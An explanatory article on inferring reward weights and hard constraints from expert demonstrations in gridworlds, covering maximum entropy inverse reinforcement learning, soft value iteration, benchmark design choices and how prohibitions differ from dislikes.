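# Gridworld tests for methods that infer preferences and hard limits from behaviour

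## Inferring what experts want and what they may not do

Constraint inference is a branch of machine learning that uses records of skilled agents' behaviour to infer which limits those agents obey. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of record to infer what the agents are trying to achieve. Researchers often test both kinds of method in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles in which an agent moves one tile at a time. There they can set the right answer in advance and withhold it from the method.

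These methods are needed because people who obey a limit seldom state it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of human drivers, who choose a top speed and a smallest acceptable gap to the next car based on traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a highway merge where a short gap is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but fast traffic in bad weather calls for a longer one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, argue for learning such limits from demonstrations because they are difficult to write by hand. Goals pose a similar problem. Driving well means trading speed against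 comfort and safety, and Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write as an explicit formula.

### The basic terms on a small grid

In a three-by-three grid, an agent starts on the top-left tile and has exactly four moves to reach the goal at the bottom right. The centre tile is grass and the other eight are bare ground.

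A state is the agent's situation at one moment. Here it is just the tile the agent occupies, so the grid has nine states. An action is something the agent can do in a state, which here means moving up, down, left or right. A transition is the step from one state to the next, and the transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. On this grid the rule is deterministic, so "right" always moves the agent one tile to the right. Transitions can also be random, as in the five-by-five grid used in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper in the field. On that grid, the agent has a 30% chance of moving in a random direction instead of the one it chose. Shaz-5 re-created the grid in code in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*.

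A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Following a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the method analyses, and in gridworld tests it is a program. The demonstrations are the expert trajectories given to the method.

What the expert wants enters through features and rewards. A feature is a measurable property of a state, or of a state and action together. "This tile is grass" is a feature with the value 1 on the centre tile and 0 elsewhere. The reward is a number that says how good it is to be in a state, and in most of this work it is linear: the method multiplies each feature by a reward weight and adds up the results,

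R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the features of state s and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. If grass has a weight of 1 and bare ground a weight of 0, a route across the centre earns 1 and a route round the edge earns 0. Linearity keeps the problem small, since a method has to find one number per feature and not one per tile. It also means that the method can express only tastes for things the designer thought to list as features.

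States, actions, transitions and reward form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make observed behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a given control law optimises. Ng and Russell extended the question to Markov decision processes.

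An expert's behaviour alone doesn't determine its reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every trajectory earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Nonzero rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. On the three-by-three grid, an expert that always crosses the grass behaves optimally whether grass is worth 0.1, 1 or 100. More data of the same kind would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, a point they credit to Stuart Russell's work in 1998.

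To break the tie, Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. Abbeel and Ng instead gave up on finding the true weights. If the learner's policy collects each feature as often, on average, as the expert does (the same amount of grass, say), the two earn the same under any reward that is linear in those features, whatever weights the expert had in mind. Matching the expert's feature counts is enough for imitation, but it doesn't produce a unique policy, because many different mixtures of routes can give the same counts.

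### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the rule that most constraint inference still builds on. Among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average feature counts, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most spread out. Any other choice would favour some routes over others for reasons that the features don't support. The result has a simple form:

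P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

Two trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. The expert is therefore noisy. It usually takes good routes but sometimes takes poor ones, and it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Scobee and Sastry multiply the reward by a number β, which sets how noisy the expert is. At β = 0 the expert moves at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. Most papers fold β into the reward weights.

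The partition function, Z, is the sum of exp(reward) over every trajectory the agent could have taken. Dividing a trajectory's exp(reward) by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It also means that a trajectory's probability depends on the rewards of the other available trajectories as well as its own.

On the three-by-three grid the sum is short enough to do by hand. With four moves the agent can reach the goal by six routes, of which four cross the grass and two go round the edge. With a grass weight of 1,

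Z = 4 × e¹ + 2 × e⁰ ≈ 12.87

so each route across the grass has a probability of about 21% and each edge route about 8%. The all-zero reward no longer fits everything. It gives Z = 6 and a probability of one sixth to each route, and a set of demonstrations in which 84 runs out of 100 cross the grass speaks clearly against that. Fitting the model to those 100 runs gives a grass weight close to 1.

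Some ambiguity remains, because adding 3 to the reward of every tile leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Each route visits five tiles, so every route gains 15, and the extra factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. A different problem would arise if the expert crossed the grass every time. The model estimates how strong a preference is from how often the expert acts against it, so with no exceptions a larger weight would always fit a little better and the estimate would grow without limit.

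To fit the weights, the method starts from a guess, calculates how much of each feature a trajectory would collect on average under the model, and compares that with the demonstrations. If the experts walk on more grass than the model predicts, the method raises the grass weight. It repeats this until the predictions match the demonstrations. Computing Z takes the most work. A ten-by-ten grid already has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end, storing at each state the sum of exp(reward) over every possible continuation from there.

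The formula is exact only when transitions are deterministic. When moves can fail at random, a trajectory's probability also depends on chance, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on what the expert chooses. Most of the grids in this literature are deterministic and don't need the approximation.

### Inferring limits under a known reward

Constraint inference applies the same approach to a different unknown, the constraints on the expert's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry's method starts with demonstrations and a nominal model, which describes the method's initial assumptions about the world and leaves out the hidden constraints. It then looks for the constraints that, when added to the nominal model, best explain what the expert did. Their example is a generic car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. A particular car on a particular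 road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates harder than its engine allows. Both limits are hard constraints, which rule out certain states or actions whatever the reward.

In the formula, a hard constraint gives any route that breaks it probability zero and removes that route from Z, which makes every remaining route more likely. If the centre tile of the small grid is forbidden, Z falls from 12.87 to 2 and each edge route rises from 8% to 50%. So if an expert is known to like grass but keeps going round the edge, its behaviour is much easier to explain with the constraint than without it.

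That argument depends on knowing that the expert likes grass. If the method did not know this, it could not rule out a grass weight of −10. An expert with that weight would cross the grass only about once in 11,000 runs, so 100 demonstrations would almost certainly all go round the edge, exactly as if the tile were forbidden. This is why the field usually takes the reward as given. Liu and colleagues explain in their benchmark paper that various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so methods assume that the reward is observable and look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the data. Later work still makes this assumption. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) includes a known reward in its definition of the problem, and Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) assume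 one for their main method, leaving the unknown-reward case to an appendix.

How reasonable the assumption is depends on where the reward comes from. Sometimes a generic goal such as "reach the exit quickly" is enough. Scobee and Sastry used a more careful method in an experiment with people walking across a room. They inferred a reward from walks across the empty floor, then added an obstacle and used the new walks to look for constraints. This method requires a record of behaviour from before the limit existed, which is often unavailable for speed limits or medical guidelines.

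A large enough penalty predicts nearly the same behaviour as a hard constraint, but the two can lead an agent to act differently in a new environment. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a small example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while a detour earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the detour. A method could infer either that the state is forbidden or that entering it carries a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the detour earns only 8, an agent that learned the penalty goes through the state, because 8.5 is more than 8, while an agent that learned the constraint still takes the detour. Avoiding the state is right if it is a pedestrian crossing with people on it, but needlessly rigid if it is a muddy patch.

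### Why the tests use made-up worlds

It is hard to use real data to check whether an inferred limit is correct. Ziebart and colleagues trained and tested their model on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers drove, against 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. This is a good test of prediction, but it could not show whether the inferred reward weights were the drivers' own, because the data contain no record of those.

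This difficulty is greater for constraints, because a method that misses a limit may predict well until the limit matters. Liu and colleagues explain that they did not use real driving records as expert demonstrations in their benchmark because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers satisfy, so there would be nothing to compare a learned constraint with. Instead, they add limits of their own choosing to a simulated environment, train a program to earn reward within them, and record what the program does. Even in the environments they call realistic, which are built from recorded highway traffic, they set the limits on speed and distance, and a trained program supplies the expert driving. The designer's limits and reward weights are the ground truth, hidden from the method and used only for scoring.

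A grid is the easiest world of this kind to work with, because its states are few enough to list, a computer can work out Z exactly, and a reader can lay the inferred constraints over a map of the true ones to see where they differ. However, Liu and colleagues warn that results from simple, deterministic environments are difficult to generalise to real applications.

Grids have been part of the field since Ng and Russell's five-by-five example. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on roads, but later models based on it were tested on grids so often that *Gridworld navigation*, a page in the documentation for the software package econirl, calls grids the "home turf" of the maximum entropy tradition. Scobee and Sastry brought grids to constraint inference in 2019 with a nine-by-nine world containing hidden constraints, which they used alongside recordings of 16 volunteers walking round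 an obstacle. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) no longer assume that the reward is known. They try to recover forbidden tiles and reward weights together, on a terrain grid where one type of expert prefers grass and the other prefers rock.

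## How the test world is built

The terrain grid of Shah and colleagues has nearly every part that such a test needs. It is an N×N grid, with N = 6 in their illustration and 5 to 10 in their experiments. An expert starts in the top-left corner and heads for a goal in the bottom-right corner. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and every move works as intended.

Each tile is grass, rock, water or normal ground. Each terrain has a feature that is 1 on tiles of that terrain and 0 on all others. A tile's reward is therefore the weight the expert gives to its terrain, so four weights describe the expert's preferences completely.

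Water is the hard constraint, so the true grid contains no move into a water tile. Scobee and Sastry explain how a designer can build such a rule into a grid. The designer first deletes from each tile's list of actions any that would break a constraint. If this leaves a tile with no permitted action, an expert that enters it is stuck, so the designer also deletes the moves that lead there, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete.

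The two types of expert are a grass-lover and a rock-lover. Both aim to reach the goal by the shortest path while travelling on their favourite terrain. Besides terrain weights, the design needs something that draws the experts to the goal, such as a penalty for each step, a large reward at the goal or a deadline. Without it, an expert that received a reward of 1 for every step on grass would do best to walk to the nearest grass tile and stand there, which the test world allows. Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid uses only a penalty, equal to the distance travelled.

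Shah and colleagues produce the demonstrations by computing a policy for each type and drawing ten trajectories from it. They then shuffle the 20 trajectories and remove the labels.

### What the method receives

The method receives the map, including the terrain of every tile, and a nominal model in which water tiles are open like any others. It also receives the 20 trajectories and the number of expert types, which is two. The designer withholds the list of forbidden tiles, both sets of reward weights and the record of which type produced which trajectory. The method must also estimate each type's share of the trajectories, starting from equal shares.

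Some of this help would be hard to get outside a test. Shah and colleagues list having to know the number of types as a limitation, because people who collect real records rarely know how many distinct kinds of behaviour are in them. The features help less obviously. The experts' preferences depend only on these four terrains, so some set of weights describes them perfectly. A designer could make the test harder by giving the experts a preference that no feature captures, such as a dislike of turning.

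The map also shows which tiles are water, but not that water is forbidden. A method could use these labels to look for a single constraint that covers all water tiles. Scobee and Sastry's method can do this because its possible constraints include features and actions as well as single tiles. Shah and colleagues' method evaluates each tile separately, so it can forbid one water tile and leave its neighbour open.

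### A grid with six paths

With new terrain, the earlier three-by-three grid becomes a small version of this test.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | start | normal | grass |
| **Middle** | normal | water | normal |
| **Bottom** | rock | normal | goal |

The agent can now move only right (R) or down (D), and it still has six paths to the goal. The path RRDD passes through the grass corner, and DDRR through the rock corner. The water in the centre blocks the other four (RDRD, RDDR, DRRD and DRDR).

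The grass-lover has a weight of +1 for grass and −1 for rock, and the rock-lover has the reverse. All other tiles, including water, have a weight of 0 for both, so only the constraint keeps the experts off water. The grass-lover earns 1 on the upper path and −1 on the lower one, and would earn 0 on any of the four paths through the centre if they were open.

These rules also prevent the expert from standing still on its favourite tile. It cannot wait or turn back, and it reaches the goal in exactly four moves whatever its preferences.

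### Soft value iteration

Shah and colleagues generate their demonstrations with soft value iteration, a variant of a standard planning algorithm. Ordinary value iteration calculates the largest total reward an agent can still collect from each tile. An agent that follows these values always takes the best action, so its runs on a deterministic grid would be identical unless two actions tied. The soft variant instead produces a noisy expert, which sometimes takes a worse action.

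It uses three formulas:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the permitted actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It adds the immediate reward to the value of wherever the action leads. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and setting it to 1 turns discounting off. V(s), the soft value of state s, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q values for that state. Ordinary value iteration would use the largest Q instead. The last formula gives the expert's policy, in which the probability of each action grows exponentially with its value.

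On the six-path grid, the calculation starts near the goal and works backwards. The steps below are for the grass-lover, which receives the reward of each tile it enters, with no discounting.

1. The two normal tiles beside the goal each have one move left. It earns 0, so both tiles have a soft value of 0.
2. The grass corner and the rock corner each have one move as well, onto one of those normal tiles. Their soft values are also 0, since the reward for a corner belongs to the move that enters it.
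3. From the top-middle tile, the move down leads into water, so the program leaves it out of the sum. The move right enters the grass and has a value of 1. The soft value of the tile is log(e¹) = 1. By the same reasoning, the middle-left tile has a soft value of −1, because its only permitted move enters the rock.
4. At the start, moving right has a value of 1 and moving down has a value of −1. The soft value is log(e¹ + e⁻¹) = log 3.09 ≈ 1.13. The probability of moving right is exp(1 − 1.13), or about 88%, which leaves 12% for moving down.

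The program then draws each trajectory by picking an action at random with these probabilities, moving the agent, and repeating until the agent reaches the goal. On this grid, only the first move is a real choice. In ten runs, the grass-lover will go through the grass about nine times and through the rock about once, and the rock-lover will do the reverse.

The 3.09 in the last step is the partition function Z for the grass-lover once the water has closed off the centre. Soft value iteration is the backward calculation that Ziebart and colleagues used to analyse behaviour, written in logarithms, and here it generates behaviour instead. On a deterministic grid without discounting, it gives every route the probability exp(reward) / Z, so the scripted experts' choices exactly match the method's assumptions about how they choose.

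The soft value is never below the value of the best action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that it exceeds that value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. At the start of the small grid, the soft value is 1.13 and the best action's value is 1. The grid of Shah and colleagues has five actions, so the gap at any tile is at most log 5, or about 1.61.

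A single backward pass works on the small grid because the agent can never return to a tile. On a grid where it can step back or stay put, the value of a tile depends on its neighbours' values, which depend on its own. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two solutions. If trajectories have a fixed maximum length, the program keeps a separate set of values for each time step and works back from the last step to the first. If they have no fixed end, it looks for a single set of values that satisfies the equations at every tile, which it can find by starting from any guess and repeatedly updating all the tiles. Kang proves that this works whenever γ is below 1, because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. With γ at 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to under 1% of what it was.

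The first formula averages over possible next states, so the procedure also works on grids where moves don't always have their intended result, though the maximum entropy model then needs a small change. The *Primer* explains that maximizing entropy over whole trajectories also counts the randomness of the world, which biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The maximum *causal* entropy model avoids this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices. On a deterministic grid the two models are the same.

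### Setting how random the experts are

A designer can make the experts more random by raising one extra parameter, the temperature α. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the probability of an action is then proportional to exp(Q / α) and the soft value is α log Σ exp(Q / α). Scobee and Sastry's version of the model uses the inverse of the temperature, β = 1 / α.

On the six-path grid, the grass-lover takes the grass path 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5 this falls to 60%, and ten runs would often look like those of an expert with no preference. At a temperature of 0.25 the grass-lover takes the rock path about once in 3,000 runs. This makes its preference obvious, but its demonstrations leave the lower half of the grid unvisited.

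*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off in setting the expert's temperature. Raising it improves coverage, the share of tiles that at least one demonstration visits, but makes the expert's choices less informative about its reward. A method that infers weights and constraints together needs informative choices to estimate the weights and wide coverage to learn which tiles are open.

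The randomness can represent mistakes by the expert. Alternatively, the expert may always pick the best option, but each option's value includes a momentary influence that the researcher cannot observe. This second interpretation comes from economics, where researchers have long used almost the same model for choices between jobs or products. Kang proves that if these influences are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of soft value iteration. Demonstrations therefore cannot reveal which interpretation is true, however many there are. The difference does not matter for a scripted expert, but it would matter to someone deciding whether a driver took an unusual route by mistake or for a reason.

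### What the other design choices control

A path covers a much smaller share of a larger grid. A shortest path between opposite corners visits 36% of the tiles on a five-by-five grid and 19% on a ten-by-ten grid. Shah and colleagues use 20 demonstrations at every grid size, so their larger grids are harder partly because the experts leave a larger share of the tiles unexplored. Computing time is a smaller concern at these sizes. With direct paths, their method took about 0.3 seconds on the smallest grid and just under 1.6 seconds on the largest.

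The position of a forbidden tile can matter more than the number of such tiles. If the centre of the six-path grid were open, the grass-lover would cross it in about 56% of its runs. Ten runs would all miss it only about once in 4,000 times, so its absence from the demonstrations is strong evidence that something keeps the expert away. But on the same open grid, the grass-lover would pass through the rock corner in only 5% of runs, and ten runs would all miss it more than half the time. If a designer forbade that corner and supplied demonstrations only from grass-lovers, even a good method would have little evidence that it was forbidden.

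Shah and colleagues make the same point about their own grid. Forbidding an unvisited tile greatly changes the likelihood of the demonstrations if the tile is on a good route, but barely changes it if the tile is at the edge. The share of forbidden tiles also matters, since on a crowded map more of the remaining routes pass through each open tile. In Scobee and Sastry's work, the true grid forbids diagonal moves up and to the left, but the start is at the bottom left and the goal at the bottom right. An agent would almost never make that move anyway, and their method does not report it as a constraint.

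More demonstrations make estimates of both preferences and limits more reliable, but extra runs by the same expert mostly revisit the same tiles. In a navigation task called FourRooms, Tran and colleagues raised the number of recorded decisions per agent from 100 to 10,000. One method pooled records from agents with different rewards, so that they filled gaps in one another's data. Across the whole range, this method recovered an agent's reward in states that agent had never visited better than methods that treated each agent alone.

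The experts on the six-path grid have opposite tastes. Together the grass-lover and the rock-lover visit every tile except the centre, so the only unvisited tile is the forbidden one. If both experts loved grass and had a low temperature, the demonstrations would cover five tiles and leave four unvisited, three of which would be permitted. The example is therefore a favourable case for constraint inference, and a designer can make the test harder by bringing the two types' tastes closer together.

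The difference between the types' weights also determines how easily a method can tell their trajectories apart. With weights of +1 and −1, the grass-lover takes the grass path in 88% of its runs and the rock-lover takes it in 12%. With weights of +0.1 and −0.1, the figures are 55% and 45%, so a single trajectory provides almost no evidence of which type produced it. Dividing all the weights by ten has the same effect on behaviour as raising the temperature from 1 to 10, so readers need to know both the weights and the temperature to judge how difficult a test is.

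### Four published grids

Scobee and Sastry, Liu and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues all use grids with hard constraints. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use soft ones in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their ten-by-ten grid has 20 goal tiles that give rewards and 10 other tiles that are "limited". Experts may enter the limited tiles, but four constraints cap the total cost of doing so. They draw each expert's rewards separately, with an average of 1 for goal tiles, 0 for the rest, and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the experts' preferences vary slightly instead of falling into two distinct types. In one experiment, the agent on the training grid has a 20% chance of taking a random action instead of the one it chose.

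The four groups also produce their experts differently. Scobee and Sastry, like Shah and colleagues, draw runs from the maximum entropy model. Liu and colleagues use a form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Their program lets the expert enter forbidden tiles but subtracts a penalty from its reward when it does. The program finds the best action for each tile, checks how often the resulting expert still breaks the constraint, and adjusts the penalty. They then run the expert and exclude any trajectory that enters a forbidden tile. They warn that the remaining trajectories may not earn the highest possible reward.

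Lindner and colleagues compute the best policy within the limits exactly, using linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear limits. The limits can make the best policy random even when there is no noise in the expert. For example, an expert that is allowed to cross a useful tile only half the time might do best to choose at random whether to cross it. Each demonstration is an expert's whole policy, which contains much more information than a single run. It is given to the method as the average number of times the expert visits each tile and takes each action there.

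| | Scobee and Sastry | Liu and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid size | 9×9 | 7×7 | 10×10 | 6×6 in the illustration, 5×5 to 10×10 in tests |
| Hidden limits | Forbidden tiles, actions and features | Forbidden tiles | Caps on visits to 10 tiles | Forbidden water tiles |
| Expert tastes | One reward, known to the method | One reward, known to the method | A different reward for each expert | Two types, grass and rock |
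| Demonstrations | 100 runs in the main example | Runs that break no constraint | Whole policies, in varying numbers | 20 unlabelled runs |
| Expert randomness | Maximum entropy model | Best action on each tile | Only what the limits require | Soft value iteration |
| Maps | One, fixed | Four, fixed | Random positions | One fixed map in the illustration |

A result on a fixed map may depend on the layout, and repeating the experiment on that map does not remove the risk. Scobee and Sastry average their error rates over 10 fresh sets of demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues repeat one comparison over 50. This reduces the effect of chance in the experts' routes, but a forbidden tile that is easy to infer because of its position stays there in every repetition.

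Lindner and colleagues place their goal tiles and limited tiles at random and average over 100 repetitions, so their results depend less on any one layout. Some random draws produce limits that no policy can satisfy all at once, so they check for this and draw new limits when it happens. A designer who scattered water at random would need a similar check that a path to the goal remains. That check would not guarantee a useful test, since some of the water would still land on tiles that no expert had any reason to enter.

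## A forbidden tile, a disliked tile and a wall

There are at least four possible reasons why no demonstration enters a tile. A wall may stand there, a rule may forbid entry, the experts may be allowed only a limited number of visits, or they may dislike the tile. A few dozen runs can look the same in all four cases, but the differences appear when the task or the surroundings change.

Shah and colleagues define a hard constraint as a set C of forbidden states. Their indicator function I equals 1 for a trajectory that never enters a state in C and 0 for every other trajectory. Adding it to the maximum entropy model gives

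P(trajectory) = I(trajectory) × exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

where Z, as before, leaves out the trajectories that break the constraint. A dislike has a weaker effect. A reward weight of −3 on a tile multiplies exp(reward) for each route across it by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and a large enough reward elsewhere on the route can make up for this.

A wall is part of the transition rule. No action leads onto the tile, so no agent can reach it, whatever its preferences. A prohibition leaves the move possible, but obedient agents never make it. A frequency limit allows visits within a budget. Lindner and colleagues attach a cost to each visit and permit any policy whose expected total cost, with later visits discounted, is at or below a threshold. If every visit has a positive cost and the threshold is zero, the frequency limit becomes a prohibition.

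| | Can an agent enter the tile? | How often do these experts enter it? | What do they do if a large reward lies across it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wall** | No | Never | Stay off |
| **Prohibition** | Yes | Never | Stay off |
| **Frequency limit** | Yes | Within the budget | Cross as often as the budget allows |
| **Dislike** | Yes | Rarely | Cross if the reward outweighs the dislike |

### Walls and rules

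The water in Shah and colleagues' grid is a wall because the grid's dynamics allow no move into it. But they want a method that infers preferences and hard limits from behaviour partly for rules that people can break, such as speed limits and cancer treatment guidelines.

On a deterministic grid with perfectly obedient experts, this difference doesn't affect inference. A wall and a prohibition remove the same routes from Z, so they produce the same demonstrations with the same probabilities.

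The equivalence fails if experts occasionally break the rule. Shah and colleagues' method considers a tile as a possible constraint only if no demonstration visits it. If each demonstration has a 1% chance of crossing a prohibited tile, a set of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one crossing, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. After one crossing the method can no longer forbid the tile, so collecting more data makes the problem worse. A test with walls cannot expose this weakness, since no demonstration passes through a wall. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't support limits that an expert generally respects but sometimes breaks, and they give a speed limit as an example.

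Random movement also distinguishes a forbidden tile from a wall, because an agent that slips can land on the tile but not inside the wall. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, point out that when movement is random, an agent can rarely reduce its chance of a violation to zero, which makes a hard constraint a poor description of what it is supposed to do. The risk of slipping can also change the demonstrations. An expert can safely walk alongside a wall, but a careful one will avoid permitted tiles next to a forbidden tile. A method that ignores this caution could mistake those permitted tiles for forbidden ones.

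The difference between a wall and a rule also matters when an agent uses what the method inferred. A wall still stops an agent that has missed it, but nothing stops the agent from breaking a rule it has missed. The agent can also check for a suspected wall by trying to walk through it, but testing a suspected rule this way may break it.

### Telling a dislike from a prohibition

Ten runs by a grass-lover that all avoid the centre of the six-path grid are strong evidence that something keeps the expert away. They are much weaker evidence that the centre is forbidden, because the expert might be allowed to cross the tile but dislike it.

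Suppose one model forbids the centre and a rival model leaves it open with a weight of −3. Both give the grass-lover a weight of +1 for grass and −1 for rock. The two partition functions are

Z (forbidden) = e¹ + e⁻¹ ≈ 3.09

Z (disliked) = e¹ + e⁻¹ + 4e⁻³ ≈ 3.29

The extra term comes from the four paths through the centre. A run along the grass path has a probability of 88.1% if the centre is forbidden and 82.7% if the expert only dislikes it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 0.06 nats. Over 20 such runs, the differences add up to 1.25 nats, so the demonstrations are about 3.5 (e¹·²⁵) times as likely if the centre is forbidden as if it is only disliked.

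Counting crossings gives the same figure. An expert with a weight of −3 would cross the centre in about 6% of its runs, so none of 20 runs would cross it 29% of the time, or about once in 3.5 attempts. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the prohibition a probability of 78%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 48 runs without a crossing, or more than 900 if the rival weight were −6.

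A single run across the tile rules out a hard constraint, because the constraint gives that run a probability of zero. But no number of runs that avoid the tile can rule out every dislike, because a strong enough dislike would always fit them.

A designer can tell the explanations apart much faster by changing the reward. Suppose a parcel worth 6 appears where an agent can collect it only by crossing the centre. For the expert with a weight of −3, crossing is now worth 3 overall, so it crosses in about 96% of its runs. The expert that obeys a prohibition still never crosses. If an expert leaves the parcel behind in a single run, that favours the prohibition by 27 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the earlier 20 runs could provide.

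The parcel also helps distinguish a frequency limit from a dislike. Without the parcel, a rule that allows the grass-lover to cross in at most 10% of its runs produces exactly the same behaviour as a weight of about −2.46. When the parcel is added, the expert that dislikes the tile crosses in 98% of its runs, while the expert with the frequency limit stays at 10%. The test can only rule out dislikes that are weaker than the reward on offer, because an expert with a weight of −20 would also ignore the parcel.

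Outside a simulation, researchers usually have to wait for such a situation to arise. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) ask whether people break the speed limit in an emergency. An emergency is a naturally occurring equivalent of the parcel, but records of ordinary driving contain few emergencies.

### A weight for terrain that nobody enters

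Shah and colleagues report reward weights for water, grass and rock. The weight for water is negative for both types of expert, which they interpret as an aversion that the method has correctly learned. The demonstrations cannot support that interpretation once the model forbids water.

As with any weight in the maximum entropy model, the method changes the water weight in proportion to a gap, called the gradient:

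change in the water weight ∝ observed water visits − expected water visits

No expert enters water, so observed visits to it are zero. Once the model treats all the water as forbidden, expected visits are also zero, and the gradient is zero at every value of the water weight. Weights of −5 and +5 give the same probability to every permitted trajectory, so no amount of data from this grid could distinguish them.

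The reported weight is negative because, in each round, the method updates the weights before it looks for forbidden tiles. It starts with random weights and an empty list of constraints, so the model treats water as open during the first update. The model therefore predicts visits to water that never happen, and the update lowers the weight.

In the six-path grid, suppose the grass and rock weights are already correct and the water weight starts at 0. The model then predicts that the expert will cross the centre in 56% of runs. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient averaged over runs, the first step lowers the water weight to −0.06. After ten steps it is about −0.5, and after a hundred it is about −2.4. It keeps falling until the method forbids the centre, and then it stops changing. Its final value therefore depends on the random starting point, the step size and the number of steps before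 the constraint is added, and a high enough starting point could leave it positive.

Agreement with the true water weight is not evidence of success either. The experts could not enter water, so they would have behaved the same way whatever weight the designer gave it. Agreement on the grass and rock weights can be evidence, because the experts had real choices involving those terrains.

Updating the weights first also weakens the evidence for the constraint. With the water weight at 0, forbidding the centre raises the log-likelihood by 0.83 nats per run. With the weight at −2.4, the gain is only 0.11 nats, because the dislike already explains most of the avoidance. Whether the method still forbids the tile depends on its stopping threshold.

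A test from June 2026 in the documentation for econirl shows a similar problem on a grid with no forbidden tiles. An expert crosses an eight-by-eight grid, and its reward combines a penalty for each step, a bonus for reaching the goal, and a term for distance from the goal. The step penalty and the distance term are the same for every action available on a tile, so they do not affect which action the expert prefers. Two of the methods tested matched the expert's choice probabilities to within 0.0004, but the documentation omits their weight estimates because the data cannot determine the three weights separately. According to the documentation, the fitting procedure for a maximum causal entropy method can drift between sets of weights that the data cannot distinguish. That method's policy collapsed in one of three repetitions.

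### How a limit hides the reward

Even without constraints, potential shaping makes rewards ambiguous in another way. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and adds Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the centre of an open six-path grid has a potential of 5, every other tile has 0 and there is no discounting, the reward for moving onto the centre falls by 5 and the reward for moving off it rises by 5. Every route through the centre has the same total as before, so the expert's behaviour doesn't change. Kang shows that no number of demonstrations can identify which of these rewards is the true one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for more general states and actions, and also proves that the reward is undetermined wherever the expert never goes.

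Terrain weights rule out this example, because they depend only on the tile and cannot cancel a penalty when the agent leaves. Restricting the features can therefore make a reward identifiable, meaning that enough data could determine it.

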